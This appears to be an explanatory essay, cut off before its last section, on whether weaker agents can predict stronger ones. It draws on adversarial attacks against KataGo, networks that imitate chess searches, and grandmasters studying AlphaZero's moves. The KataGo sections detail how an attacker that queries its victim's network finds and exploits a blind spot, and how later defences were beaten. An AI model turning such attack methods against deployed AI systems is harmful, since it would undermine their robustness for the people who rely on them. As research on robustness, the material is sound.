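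That is a conjecture, and proving it has been difficult even for one simple system. In 2011 Zwirn and Delahaye formally defined irreducibility but left open the problem of showing that any explicit example meets the definition. Wolfram, in *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, offers a prize for settling whether finding the nth cell in Rule 30's centre column takes at least on the order of n steps. *Diagonal Bases and Diagonal Periods of Elementary Cellular Automata* (September 2026) still treats the question as open. Rule 30 is a table with eight entries. Deep Blue's program is vastly more complicated, and nobody has shown that it is irreducible. An unpruned chess search is reducible, since alpha-beta pruning gets the same result while skipping most of the steps.

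So a faster predictor of Deep Blue may exist. If someone found a way to work out its moves by hand in three minutes, Vinge's Principle would still hold, because anyone who learned the method would no longer be the weaker player. But a shortcut that needs a computer, such as a neural network trained to guess what a search will choose, would let a weak player predict the moves accurately without becoming any better at playing unaided.

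## A Go attacker that consulted a copy of its opponent

Someone who can't work out a program's moves by hand can predict them by running a second copy of the program. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) used a similar method in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* against KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained an attacker that forecast KataGo's replies by querying KataGo's own neural network. The attacker won most of its games against KataGo, although it loses to amateurs.

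### How the attacker chose its moves

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid, and each tries to control more of the board. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. The Go program KataGo has a network that takes in a position and gives a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. KataGo can play from the move probabilities alone, or it can first search through possible continuations. The amount of search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions KataGo examines per move.

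The attacker's network was much smaller than KataGo's and needed about a 48th of the computation per position. It began with random weights and learned from about a million games, most of them against successively stronger versions of KataGo. The attacker could feed any position into KataGo's network and read the output, but had no access to its weights. To choose a move, the attacker repeated the following steps, usually 600 times.

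1. Start from the current board and follow the tree of continuations examined so far.
2. At the attacker's own turns, pick a move that has done well in the search or that the search has rarely tried, with guidance from the attacker's network.
3. At KataGo's turns, feed the position into KataGo's network and draw a move at random from the probabilities it gives.
4. On reaching a position that is not yet in the tree, add it and update the averages for the moves that led there.

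The attacker then favoured the move that its search had explored most.

The attacker's search assumed that its opponent would reply as KataGo's network does, whereas Deep Blue's search assumed the best reply. A trap that the network tends to fall into therefore scores well in the attacker's search, even if any sensible player would avoid it.

Step 3 gives the true odds of KataGo's moves when KataGo plays without search. When KataGo does search, the bare network only approximates it and is usually a weaker player. Wang and colleagues therefore built a second version of the attacker, which ran KataGo's full search at each of KataGo's turns in the tree. This multiplies the computation by the number of visits KataGo uses. Against KataGo at 4,096 visits, an attacker that searches 600 positions would need about 2.5 million visits to choose one move.

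### Wins against KataGo, losses to novices

The first attacker won 99.9 percent of its games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. Wang and colleagues then patched KataGo to prevent early passes, and the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

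The researchers repeated the training against the patched program and got an attacker that lures KataGo into building a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo could usually save the ring with a simple move that a human would find. But for most of the game its network estimates a chance of winning above 99 percent, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture. David Wu, KataGo's developer, suspects that information travels round the ring inside the network, which counts the same empty points several times and so overestimates the ring's safety.

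This second attacker also beat the unpatched KataGo, at every search setting that Wang and colleagues report for it:

| KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

By the paper's estimate, KataGo plays like a weak professional without search and is more than 600 Elo points above the best human at 512 visits. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. Training the attacker used 14 percent of KataGo's training compute. An earlier version that used 7.6 percent won 94 percent of its games against the patched program at 4,096 visits.

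Tony Wang, a novice at Go, beat the same attacker by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another. On a public server it played over 2,300 games and ranked around 17 kyu, a beginner's grade. These results slightly understate what the method could do, because the attacker predicted its human opponents' moves as if they were KataGo's, as the project's page *Human games* acknowledges. Wang and colleagues conjecture that an accurate model of the humans would not have helped much, since the attacker also did poorly against versions of KataGo it had not trained on.

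KataGo beats professionals, novices beat the attacker, and the attacker beats KataGo. Elo ratings can't represent this cycle because they rank all players on a single scale. If competence at Go is the average score against a fixed set of opponents, the attacker is excellent when the only opponent is KataGo and terrible when the opponents are people. The attacker is weaker than KataGo only in the second, more usual sense, and in that sense a weaker player had useful forecasts of a much stronger one.

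### Whose competence was it?

A defender of Vinge's Principle can reply that the predictor was the attacker together with KataGo's network, and that this combined system is at least as competent as KataGo. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) similarly observe in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that an attacker with its victim's weights can win half of its games without any training by playing as the victim.

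Anyone who can feed positions into KataGo's network can play as well as KataGo by running KataGo's own search on top of it. The attacker examined up to 600 positions per move, and KataGo is superhuman when it searches that many. The attacker and its copy of KataGo therefore had everything needed for superhuman play. This is consistent with the original argument, which concludes only that a successful predictor has at least one way of playing as well as its target.

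The reply is correct, but it makes the principle much less informative, because a system that contains KataGo can of course play as well as KataGo. People who invoke the principle usually want to know whether a particular weaker agent, such as a human programmer, can foresee what a stronger one will do. A programmer with a copy of the stronger agent can, even if we count the programmer and the copy as one competent system.

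The combined system also lost to novices, because it used KataGo's network only to predict replies and never to choose its own moves. It was therefore "at least as competent" only in the sense that someone could have rewritten the program to play well using the same parts.

It seems better to say that the copy had the competence and the attacker borrowed it, like the amateur who reads out a chess program's moves from a laptop. Arbital's phrase "without machine aid" excludes this kind of borrowing from the principle, and any version meant to apply to people with computers has to keep that phrase.

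### Imperfect forecasts were enough

All the wins in the table came from the version of the attacker that used less compute, which predicted KataGo's replies from its network alone, without search. When KataGo searched with ten million visits, far more than these predictions accounted for, the attacker still won 72 percent of the games.

Better forecasts sometimes helped. Against KataGo at 8 visits, the first attacker won 15 percent of its games when it sampled from the bare network and 88 percent when it simulated the search. At 16 visits, it won only 8 percent even with the simulation. Wang and colleagues also took five positions in which the second attacker, playing KataGo at a million visits, had made a mistake that lost a game it had been winning. With enough simulated search, it found the right move in all five, but the amount it needed ranged from 10 to 100,000 visits. In some other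 losses, the attacker had delayed capturing the ring because it wrongly forecast that KataGo would leave the ring undefended for another turn.

For the fully trained attacker, though, simulating KataGo's search did not improve its results against KataGo at up to 128 visits, the most that Wang and colleagues had the compute to test. Letting the attacker search more than 600 positions of its own didn't help either. The attacker did not need to predict KataGo's next move because it had found a mistake that KataGo makes repeatedly, through many different sequences of moves. Wang and colleagues also took five positions from games that KataGo had lost at a million visits and gave it a billion visits to find the saving move. It chose a losing move every time.

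Kellin Pelrine, an expert player on the team, then exploited the same weakness without consulting a copy of the bot. After studying the attacker's games, he won 14 of 15 games against the strongest KataGo bot on a public server, with no help from a computer. He even won after giving the bot nine free stones at the start. Pelrine could not have predicted most of the bot's moves, but he could be fairly sure that it would fail to rescue a ring of stones.

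This resembles Vingean uncertainty, except that Pelrine was sure the stronger player would fail. People usually trust a strong agent to succeed because of its record. KataGo's record was superb, but it came from games in which rings are rare.

The attacker's strategy also worked occasionally against two other superhuman programs it had not played before, even though it still predicted their replies with KataGo's network. It won 6.1 percent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo. Those rates are low, but even the best humans almost never beat either program.

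### Attempts to remove the weakness

In December 2022 Wu began using positions with rings to start about 0.08 percent of KataGo's training games. By May 2023 the original attacker lost all 400 games against a new version at 1,600 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the new networks, and it won 47 percent of its games at 4,096 visits, again by capturing rings.

Tseng and colleagues tested three defences, and new attackers beat all of them.

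- **More training on known traps.** A version of KataGo from May 2024 had trained on such positions for well over a year. A new attacker beat it in 75 percent of games at 4,096 visits and 56 percent at 65,536. The attacker's training took 9 percent as much compute as KataGo's.
- **Repeated rounds of attack and defence.** After nine rounds, the defended program could beat every earlier attacker. The last attacker still won 42 percent of its games at 65,536 visits. Another attacker, trained with 5 percent of the program's compute, won 81 percent at 512 visits but only 4 percent at 4,096.
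- **A different kind of network.** KataGo's network was convolutional, meaning that it builds up its picture of the board from small neighbourhoods. Tseng and colleagues trained a transformer, which can relate distant points directly, and it lost 78 percent of its games at 65,536 visits. This attacker had used more than four times as much training compute as its victim, so the result is weaker evidence of a cheap attack. It does show that convolution was not the sole cause.

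The attacker that won 81 percent of its games needed a copy of its victim in training, to discover what worked. It also consulted the copy during games, which made it far more effective but was not essential. When it played without any search, and so without consulting the copy, it still won 13 percent of its games.

Researchers have since looked for ways to find such weaknesses with less computation. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, which searches for situations where a game-playing agent does badly, without training an attacker. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) describes attacks on models that have learned a board game from sequences of moves. One attacker uses the model's own probabilities to pick the legal move most likely to draw an illegal reply. This is the same as the Go attacker's third step, except that it looks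 only one reply ahead.

KataGo now has transformer networks. The analysis service AI Sensei, in *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, reports that they misread complicated fights less often. Given the earlier transformer's losses, this is only weak evidence that they handle rings well.

A human can also beat KataGo without exploiting a known weakness, if given a handicap. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, won a three-game match 2–1 with a two-stone handicap, as 信報's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026) reports. KataGo had only 20 seconds for each move. According to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report, the handicap was worth about 17 points, and Shin planned to protect that lead in the second game. The same report observes that when a program starts a fight, its human opponent can be almost certain that it has a good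 continuation, so strong players do best to avoid fighting. They can't say what the continuation is, so this is an ordinary case of Vingean uncertainty.

### What it takes to have a copy

To predict a program's moves with a copy, a predictor needs access to the same version of the program. KataGo is free to download, but the companies behind the Go programs Golaxy and FineArt keep theirs private. Programs can also change, as Deep Blue did between games.

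The copy also has to receive the same inputs as the opponent. KataGo's network takes in the stones on the board, recent moves and the ruleset, all of which both players can see. In poker, a copy of the opponent's program is much less useful to someone who can't see the opponent's cards.

Two copies of KataGo can choose different moves even when given the same inputs. Its search is partly random, and the program can also pick its final move at random from those it explored most. A copy with a different random seed, the number that determines the program's random choices, has the same probability of choosing each move but may not choose the same one. Even if the seeds match, small timing differences can change the result when a search runs on many processors at once. An agent that randomises on purpose can prevent even a perfect copy from reliably predicting its exact moves.

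Finally, the predictor needs enough computing power. Forecasting one reply on a known board takes one run of the opponent's search, so a predictor with equal hardware can forecast as fast as the opponent plays. Choosing a move by comparing the opponent's likely replies to many alternatives takes hundreds of runs, which is why Wang and colleagues mostly used the opponent's network without its search.

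A predictor with all of this can still miss something important, because a copy gives answers only for the positions someone feeds into it. KataGo had been public since 2019 and professionals used it to analyse their games, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody exploited its blindness to rings until they did in 2022.

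## Networks trained to predict what a search will choose

The Go attacker forecast KataGo's replies by consulting KataGo's own network. A predictor can also learn from many of a program's past choices and then forecast new ones without consulting the program. A policy network trained on a search's choices does this. Given a position, it assigns a probability to each move in one pass, without examining any later positions. The network can then play by choosing the most probable move in every position. The argument for Vinge's Principle has the predictor play in the stronger player's place in this way, and researchers have done this many times and rated the results.

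### From human moves to the program's own search

Each training example pairs a position with the move the stronger player chose there. For each example, the training program slightly adjusts the network's weights to reduce −log p, where p is the probability the network gave that move. This penalty is zero when p is 1 and grows without limit as p approaches 0.

In 2016 AlphaGo, the Go program from the AI company DeepMind, used a network trained on 30 million positions from an online Go server. In positions held back from training, the network predicted the human expert's move 57.0 percent of the time. The best earlier result from another group was 44.4 percent. Small improvements in accuracy led to large improvements in playing strength. This was not guaranteed, since a network could match all the routine moves and still play badly in the fights that decide games. AlphaGo combined this network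 with search and with a second network that estimated who would win. In March 2016 a version of it beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles.

DeepMind's AlphaZero (2017) learned from its own search, without human games. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, learns the same way, as Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) describe in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*.

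1. The program plays games against itself and searches before each move. Moves that the network rates as likely, or that lead to positions it scores well, get more visits from the search.
2. The program plays the move with the most visits.
3. Training adjusts the network's move probabilities towards the share of visits each move received, and its estimate of who will win towards the actual result of the game.
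4. The improved network guides the search in the next round of games.

The network is therefore always learning to predict a stronger player than itself, and that player gets stronger as the network improves. If the network predicted the search perfectly, searching would no longer change the program's choice of move, and the network would have nothing more to learn from the visit counts.

### Imitating Stockfish

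Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained networks with up to 270 million parameters to imitate Stockfish 16, which was then the strongest chess engine and relies on search. Stockfish spent 50 milliseconds on each legal move in the positions from 10 million human games on the website Lichess, producing 15.3 billion estimates of the chance of winning after a given move. The networks learned to predict these estimates. To play, the program used a network to score each legal move and chose the highest-scoring one.

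In a tournament between programs, the largest network earned an Elo rating of 2299, and the version of Stockfish that had labelled the data earned 2711. A player rated 412 points below an opponent can expect to score about 8.5 points in 100 games. But the network took an average of 57 milliseconds to choose a move, while Stockfish took about 1.5 seconds.

In blitz games against people on Lichess, the same network reached 2895. This rating can't be compared directly with Stockfish's, because the two come from different pools of players. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that people may resign lost positions that a program would play on, and may punish the network's tactical mistakes less often, which would raise its rating. They call 2895 grandmaster level. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, prefer "master", because nobody has tested these networks at the slow time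 limits of serious tournaments. The only human games they know of outside online blitz are five against a player rated above 2100. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports that one of Leela's networks won all five without search.

The imitator also needed help from Stockfish during play. The training data scored every forced checkmate as a 100 percent chance of winning, so the network's scores did not distinguish a mate in three moves from a mate in five. It sometimes switched between winning plans and failed to finish the game. Ruoss and colleagues added a rule for positions where the network scored its top five moves above 99 percent. If Stockfish's scores confirmed this, the program played whichever of the five Stockfish ranked highest. In those positions the program borrowed competence, as the Go attacker did, but only to finish games it was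 already winning.

The same tournament included AlphaZero and Leela, with and without search. The middle column gives ratings for playing the move that leads to the position the network scores best, which amounts to looking one move ahead.

| Program | Most probable move | Best-scoring position | With search (400 simulations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

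Playing directly from the move probabilities left AlphaZero 693 rating points below its own search and Leela 566 points below. Leela's networks have since improved. On nearly the same scale, *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) rates a newer one at 2374 when it chooses by move probabilities and 2466 when it chooses by position scores. The newer network also adds over 100 points to the full engine, so play with search has improved too. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) quotes April 2026 ratings of 3444 for Leela and 3652 for Stockfish, both with search, but these come from another rating pool.

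### How agreement relates to strength

Move agreement is the share of positions in which a predictor picks the same move as the stronger agent. Ruoss and colleagues measured it for small networks trained to predict different things. They also tested the networks on puzzles, which are positions with one clearly winning line, and counted a puzzle as solved only if the network found every move. A network trained to predict Stockfish's score for each move agreed with Stockfish in 63.0 percent of positions and solved 83.3 percent of the puzzles. One trained to predict Stockfish's chosen move agreed in 56.7 percent and solved 65.7 percent. The two networks therefore differed by about 6 points in agreement but by nearly 18 points on puzzles.

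Part of the difference came from the amount of data, because scoring every legal move gives about 30 times as many examples as recording only the best one. But when Ruoss and colleagues gave both networks 40 million examples, the network trained on scores was still 252 Elo points stronger. They think the direct predictor does worse because its training data contain less information. A record of the best move doesn't show whether the second-best move was almost as good or would have lost the queen.

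They also varied Stockfish's strength by giving it between 0.05 and 0.5 seconds per move, and trained and tested a separate network on each version's choices. The networks' agreement with Stockfish rose slightly as it got more time, from 62.2 to 63.0 percent. This is evidence, at least over this range, against Yampolskiy's rule of thumb that a predictor's surprise grows with the gap in intelligence. One possible reason for the rise is that the move Stockfish chooses depends less on exactly when it stops if it searches for longer.

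People are no easier to predict than engines. Monroe and colleagues also trained a network, Maia-3, on human games. Given both players' ratings and the recent moves, it predicted the player's move in 57.1 percent of positions from online blitz games. The small networks matched Stockfish's choice about as often, although the human test left out the first ten moves of each game, which are the easiest to memorise.

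*Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* (Ye, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports ten chess programs' agreement with Stockfish and their tournament ratings. The paper's own method, diffusion, starts from a masked sequence and fills it in over repeated steps, predicting the next move together with the moves and positions in Stockfish's predicted continuation. The other programs are networks trained on moves or scores, and a version that combines two of those networks with an AlphaZero-style search.

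| Player | Training games | Agreement | Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position scores | 10,000 | 21.45% | 1028 | 12.20% |
| Moves | 10,000 | 22.10% | 1075 | 3.95% |
| Search with networks | 10,000 | 27.34% | 1186 | 6.85% |
| Position scores | 100,000 | 28.89% | 1078 | 17.42% |
| Move scores | 10,000 | 31.50% | 1294 | 12.74% |
| Moves | 100,000 | 36.58% | 1467 | 20.83% |
| Search with networks | 100,000 | 38.05% | 1469 | 20.71% |
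| Move scores | 100,000 | 39.76% | 1521 | 24.25% |
| Diffusion | 10,000 | 41.31% | 1728 | 39.49% |
| Diffusion | 100,000 | 48.66% | 1995 | 58.46% |

Agreement predicts strength well here, with only one of the 45 pairs of players out of order. In that pair, the player with 28.89 percent agreement is 108 points weaker than the one with 27.34 percent, even though it solves more than twice as many puzzles. It is only 3 points stronger than the player with 22.10 percent.

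In the table, each additional percentage point of agreement goes with about 36 rating points. Monroe and colleagues found a similar rate for networks trained on Leela's search, where a better way of representing the board added 1.9 percentage points of agreement and 83 rating points. But Stockfish, which by definition agrees with itself in every position, is rated 2689 in Ye and colleagues' tournament, only 694 points above the best diffusion player. That is about 14 rating points for each remaining percentage point of agreement, so many of the remaining disagreements probably have little effect on playing strength.

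A fairly weak player can also have high agreement. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a 270-million-parameter network to predict Stockfish's move directly. It named the first choice of a newer Stockfish in 56.3 percent of ordinary test positions. Yet in very fast games on Lichess its rating was 1550, better than 48.5 percent of players. In a separate tournament it finished between the third and fourth of Stockfish's weakest settings. A player of roughly average online strength was therefore naming a superhuman engine's exact move more often than not. (Some of its weakness comes from seeing only the current board, which makes it prone to draws by repetition.)

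### What the networks have learned

There is evidence that Leela's network looks ahead when it predicts a search's choice, although a network could in principle make such predictions from surface patterns alone. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, trained a simple classifier on the network's internal activations to predict the best move two turns ahead. It was 92 percent accurate in positions where Leela found a single best line. Disturbing the activations on the squares of those future moves also had an unusually large effect on the network's choice, so the network was using the information. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found signs of look-ahead up to seven moves deep and along more than one line at a time, though this varied greatly with the position.

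This is to be expected if the argument for Vinge's Principle is right. The network predicts what a chess search will choose partly by working out chess moves, so the same ability improves both its predictions and its play. But the network has to look ahead within a fixed number of layers, while a search can continue until its time runs out.

These networks also generalize less well than a search does. In Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces on the back row, Stockfish can search as usual, but a network must predict moves from starting positions it never saw in training. The rating of Ruoss and colleagues' smallest network fell from 2054 in ordinary blitz to 1539 in Chess960. Mészáros and colleagues' network fell from third to fifth place out of six in tournaments against weakened versions of Stockfish. In positions the team invented with as many as 15 white knights, the network matched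 Stockfish's first choice only 2 percent of the time, although 90 percent of its moves were still legal. An agreement rate therefore applies only to the kind of position used to measure it.

### From misses per move to points per game

Foster and colleagues' bound for imitators limits the number of points lost to wrong forecasts. Suppose that the strong player makes T moves in a game, and that a predictor watching the game gets each move wrong with probability at most e. The bound for chess then follows in four steps.

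1. The chance of at least one wrong forecast in the game is at most the sum of the chances for the separate moves, which is T × e.
2. Now let the predictor play its own forecasts against the same opponent. Its game is identical to the strong player's until its first wrong forecast.
3. If there is no wrong forecast, the result is the same. If there is one, the result can differ by at most one point, since that is all a game is worth.
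4. The two expected scores therefore differ by at most T × e.

For 40 moves and an error rate of 0.01 per move, the limit is 0.4 of a point. If errors were independent, about 33 percent of games would contain at least one miss (1 − 0.99⁴⁰), so the limit is only slightly too high.

Ruoss and colleagues' small network had 63.0 percent agreement, an error rate of 0.37. Over a 40-move game, the limit is then 14.8 points, which guarantees nothing because a game is worth only one point. The limit becomes informative only when agreement exceeds 97.5 percent, far above any figure in the studies of ordinary positions. If errors were independent, the network would match all 40 moves in about one game in 100 million.

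The limit is so loose because it treats the first miss as if it lost the game. A more exact calculation takes the cost of each miss into account. Let S(k) be the average score if the predictor makes the first k moves and the strong player makes the rest. Then S(0) is the strong player's score and S(T) is the predictor's. Going from S(k−1) to S(k) changes only who makes move k. If the forecast for that move is right, nothing changes, so the average loss at that step is the chance of a miss times its average cost. Adding up the steps gives

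S(0) − S(T) = p₁c₁ + p₂c₂ + … + p_T c_T

where p is the chance of a miss at each move and c is the average number of points it costs if the strong player takes over afterwards. The chances apply to positions that the predictor's own play leads to, which may be unlike those in the strong player's games. A cost can also be negative, if the strong player's move was a mistake and the predictor happened to avoid it.

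A rough estimate suggests that most of the Stockfish imitator's misses must do little damage. Against an identical copy of itself, Stockfish would score 0.5 per game. The large network would score about 0.085, a shortfall of 0.415. If it missed 37 percent of its moves, as the small network did on positions from human games, it would make about 15 misses in a 40-move game and lose an average of 0.028 of a point on each. The same shortfall could also come from a few serious mistakes. A blunder that turns an even position into a lost one loses half a point, so five such blunders in every six games would account for the whole gap, even if all the other misses were harmless.

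The equation also explains how a club player could predict 39 of Deep Blue's 40 moves (97.5 percent) and still lose every game, because one wrong move can be enough to lose.

### Ties and decisive moves

A network's rate of agreement with the search understates how well it plays, because many of the moves counted as wrong are just as good. When Stockfish scored two moves equally, Ruoss and colleagues arbitrarily labelled one as best and counted a network that chose the other as wrong. Monroe and colleagues note that even an ideal network would agree with Leela well under 100 percent of the time, both for this reason and because Leela's self-play is partly random.

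Mészáros and colleagues measured this effect by checking how often the network's move was among Stockfish's top few. In ordinary test positions, the network chose Stockfish's first choice 56.3 percent of the time, one of its top three moves 79.5 percent of the time, and one of its top five 86.6 percent of the time. In the starting positions of Chess960, where many moves are reasonable, it matched the first choice 22.7 percent of the time and one of the top five 66.4 percent of the time. In puzzles, where usually only one move is good, it matched the first choice 70.5 percent of the time.

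Some of the remaining misses lose games. Ruoss and colleagues asked players of master strength to review their largest network's games, and found that in most of its losses to other programs, a single tactical blunder decided the game. In one game the network rated capturing a knight with a rook far above other moves and scored its own side as better. Stockfish ranked a knight move higher and scored the network's side as worse. By the next move the network's evaluation matched Stockfish's, but the network had already made the capture.

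Sandmann and colleagues studied misses like these in Leela's network. For each of the network's 15 layers, they checked which move it would choose if processing stopped there. In thousands of puzzles, a middle layer had the right move but the final layers replaced it. Of these puzzles, 87 percent required a sacrifice and 46 percent ended in checkmate, and the network usually played a quiet move instead. The look-ahead Jenner and colleagues had found still worked in these positions. The cause seems to be a preference for safe play, which is sensible in most positions. When Sandmann and colleagues adjusted the network's activations to weaken that preference, the network solved 72 percent of the puzzles.

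Ties can't explain these errors. Sandmann and colleagues ran the search from Leela's self-play training on the same puzzles, and on average it gave 93 percent of its visits to the winning move. The network therefore failed to predict the search's choice even where the search strongly favored one move. Because the puzzles are a selected set, they don't show how often this happens in ordinary games.

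Miłosz and colleagues tested a newer Leela network on 100,000 puzzles, containing about 232,000 positions in which it had to choose a move. It chose wrongly in 6,840 of them, or 3 percent, and in 71 percent of those the solution was its second choice. Its top two moves therefore included the solution in about 99 percent of the positions.

### Training on puzzles alone

Training a network further on decisive moves alone can make it better at puzzles but weaker in full games. In August 2026, as a comparison for their main experiment, Miłosz and colleagues trained the same Leela network further on puzzle solutions, leaving out the puzzles they would use for testing. Its accuracy rose from 93.85 to 96.80 percent on the 100,000 test puzzles and from 60 to 68 percent on a set of especially hard puzzles. But its playing strength fell by 258 Elo points. In 1,000 games against the original network,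 it won 169, drew 101 and lost 730.

Miłosz and colleagues blame the choice of training positions. Every puzzle contains a winning move, while most positions in a game don't, and a player has to make dozens of ordinary moves before a tactic decides the game. In terms of the equation above, the extra training probably made misses rarer in positions with a winning tactic and more frequent or more damaging elsewhere.

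Their main experiment tested whether imitating a search is the best way to train a network that will play without one. They doubted this, partly because the search's visit counts are only a rough guide to the best move for a player that can't search afterwards. For example, a sacrifice that wins for a player who can calculate the follow-up may lose for one who can't. The network also makes different mistakes from the search, so it reaches different positions. They therefore trained the network on games it played against itself without search, rewarding good results instead of agreement with the search. The best version gained about 17 points, a small improvement compared with the hundreds of points that separated AlphaZero's and Leela's earlier networks from their own searches.

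## Grandmasters asked to find AlphaZero's moves

A neural network can learn to predict the result of a chess search from billions of examples. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tested whether four of the world's best players could learn to find AlphaZero's moves from 12 or 16 examples. The players, Vladimir Kramnik, Gukesh Dommaraju, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, have all held a world title. The journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), adds puzzle counts and a discussion of rival explanations.

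### How the positions were chosen

Grandmasters already know what to do in most positions, so they would have learned little from ordinary positions. Schut and colleagues searched in four steps for ideas that AlphaZero uses and humans don't.

1. They took two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, and kept positions from AlphaZero's games where the two versions preferred different moves. At that distance the stronger version would score about 61 points in 100 games against the weaker.
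2. In each position they compared the line that AlphaZero's search preferred with lines it had rejected. They looked for a pattern in the network's internal activations that was consistently stronger along the preferred line, or consistently weaker if the plan was to avoid something. They call such a pattern a concept.
3. They looked for an earlier version of the network that rarely found AlphaZero's move in examples of the concept, trained it on some of them, and checked whether it did better on the rest. This step removed 97.6 percent of the concepts.
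4. They tried to rebuild each remaining concept from the activation patterns in AlphaZero's games, and then from those in grandmasters' games. They dropped the concept unless AlphaZero's games gave the better match, which removed another 27.1 percent.

Fewer than 2% of the concepts passed every step. The last step shows only that AlphaZero's games represent a concept better than grandmasters' games do, so a human may still have had the idea before. Schut and colleagues accept that a new concept may be closely related to familiar ones, such as giving up a piece for a long-term advantage.

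The first step made the puzzles very hard. Even a version of AlphaZero only slightly weaker than the best one preferred a different move.

### Three phases and four results

Each player worked on three or four concepts. In the first phase, they had two hours to solve four puzzles per concept. In the second, they spent an hour reviewing the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines. In the third, they had two hours to solve new puzzles on the same concepts. Schut and colleagues randomly assigned puzzles to the first and third phases, and never told the players what concept a puzzle illustrated.

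According to the 2023 preprint, the players had to give the move they would play themselves, not predict AlphaZero's. The right move with the wrong reasoning counted as a miss, so the players may have matched AlphaZero's moves slightly more often than these scores indicate.

| Player | Before | After | Extra puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 5 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) | 3 |
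| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 2 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) | 1 |

The journal version gives the last player's second score as 7 of 15, but the 6 percent gain listed beside it fits 7 of 16. Schut and colleagues don't reveal which player is which. The four players' combined score rose from 13 of 52 puzzles (25 percent) to 24 (46 percent).

### Luck, practice and the missing comparison group

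If a player has a one-in-three chance of solving each of 12 puzzles, luck alone will typically change the score by about two from one set to the next. The gains of one, two and three puzzles could therefore each be luck, but the total gain of 11 is harder to explain that way.

Schut and colleagues also break the results down by concept. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two, for an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. They report a standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain about seven standard errors from zero. This standard error looks too small. With eight rises, three ties and two falls adding up to a gain of 11 puzzles, the usual formula gives at least about 0.3. That puts the average gain less than three standard errors from zero, which is decent evidence of improvement but much weaker than the published standard error implies.

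Even if the improvement was real, the lesson may not have caused it. Nobody took both tests without studying AlphaZero's lines in between, so the study can't separate the effect of the lines from the effect of two hours' practice on strange puzzles. The players may just have learned to distrust the natural move. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility and reply that top players already look for non-obvious ideas routinely, so a hint to do so should affect them less. But one of these players missed all 12 puzzles in the first phase, and so could still have improved a lot from a hint.

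The players also got different puzzles before and after. The random split keeps this from favouring either phase on average, but with only four puzzles per concept in each phase, one easy puzzle noticeably changes the score. Each player also got different concepts, so the scores can't show which player learned best or which concepts are easiest to teach.

Schut and colleagues did have a comparison group for their neural networks. They trained one copy of an early AlphaZero network on examples of a concept and another on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The first copy then agreed with AlphaZero more often than the second, both on new examples of the concept and on random positions. So the examples contained something worth learning, at least for a network that went through them 50 times, while the grandmasters had an hour.

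### The bishop move that a grandmaster missed

In one first-phase puzzle, White has to choose a ninth move. The grandmaster chose 9.Be3, which puts a bishop on e3, close to the centre, where it helps to control the board. Chess teachers recommend this sort of move. AlphaZero played 9.Bg5, which puts the same bishop two rows further up the board.

Black can chase the bishop away by pushing a pawn to h6. The bishop then retreats to e3, the square the grandmaster had picked. Each side has spent one extra move, so the position is the same as the grandmaster's except that Black's pawn is on h6 instead of h7.

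That pawn helps shelter Black's king, which moves behind it on the next turn. After a few exchanges White's queen is in the middle of the board, and Black moves a knight aside so that a bishop attacks it. White ignores the threat and takes the knight. Black takes the queen, and White takes the bishop. By the usual count White has given up nine points of material for six, with no immediate gain. But White is better because the pawn on h6 has weakened the king's shelter, and would be losing if the pawn were still on h7.

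The grandmaster correctly predicted where the bishop would end up but got the next move wrong. To find that move for the right reason, a player has to see the queen sacrifice four moves later and notice that it depends on a pawn moving one square. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before the lesson and two of four after it.

Human principles such as controlling the centre lead naturally to Be3. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) looked for such principles inside another grandmaster-level network. The early layers encoded them with up to 85 percent accuracy, but accuracy fell to 50 to 65 percent in the deeper layers, which account for the network's superior play. If AlphaZero's network is similar, this may partly explain why people who reason from these principles find only some of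 its moves.

### How often players agree with an engine

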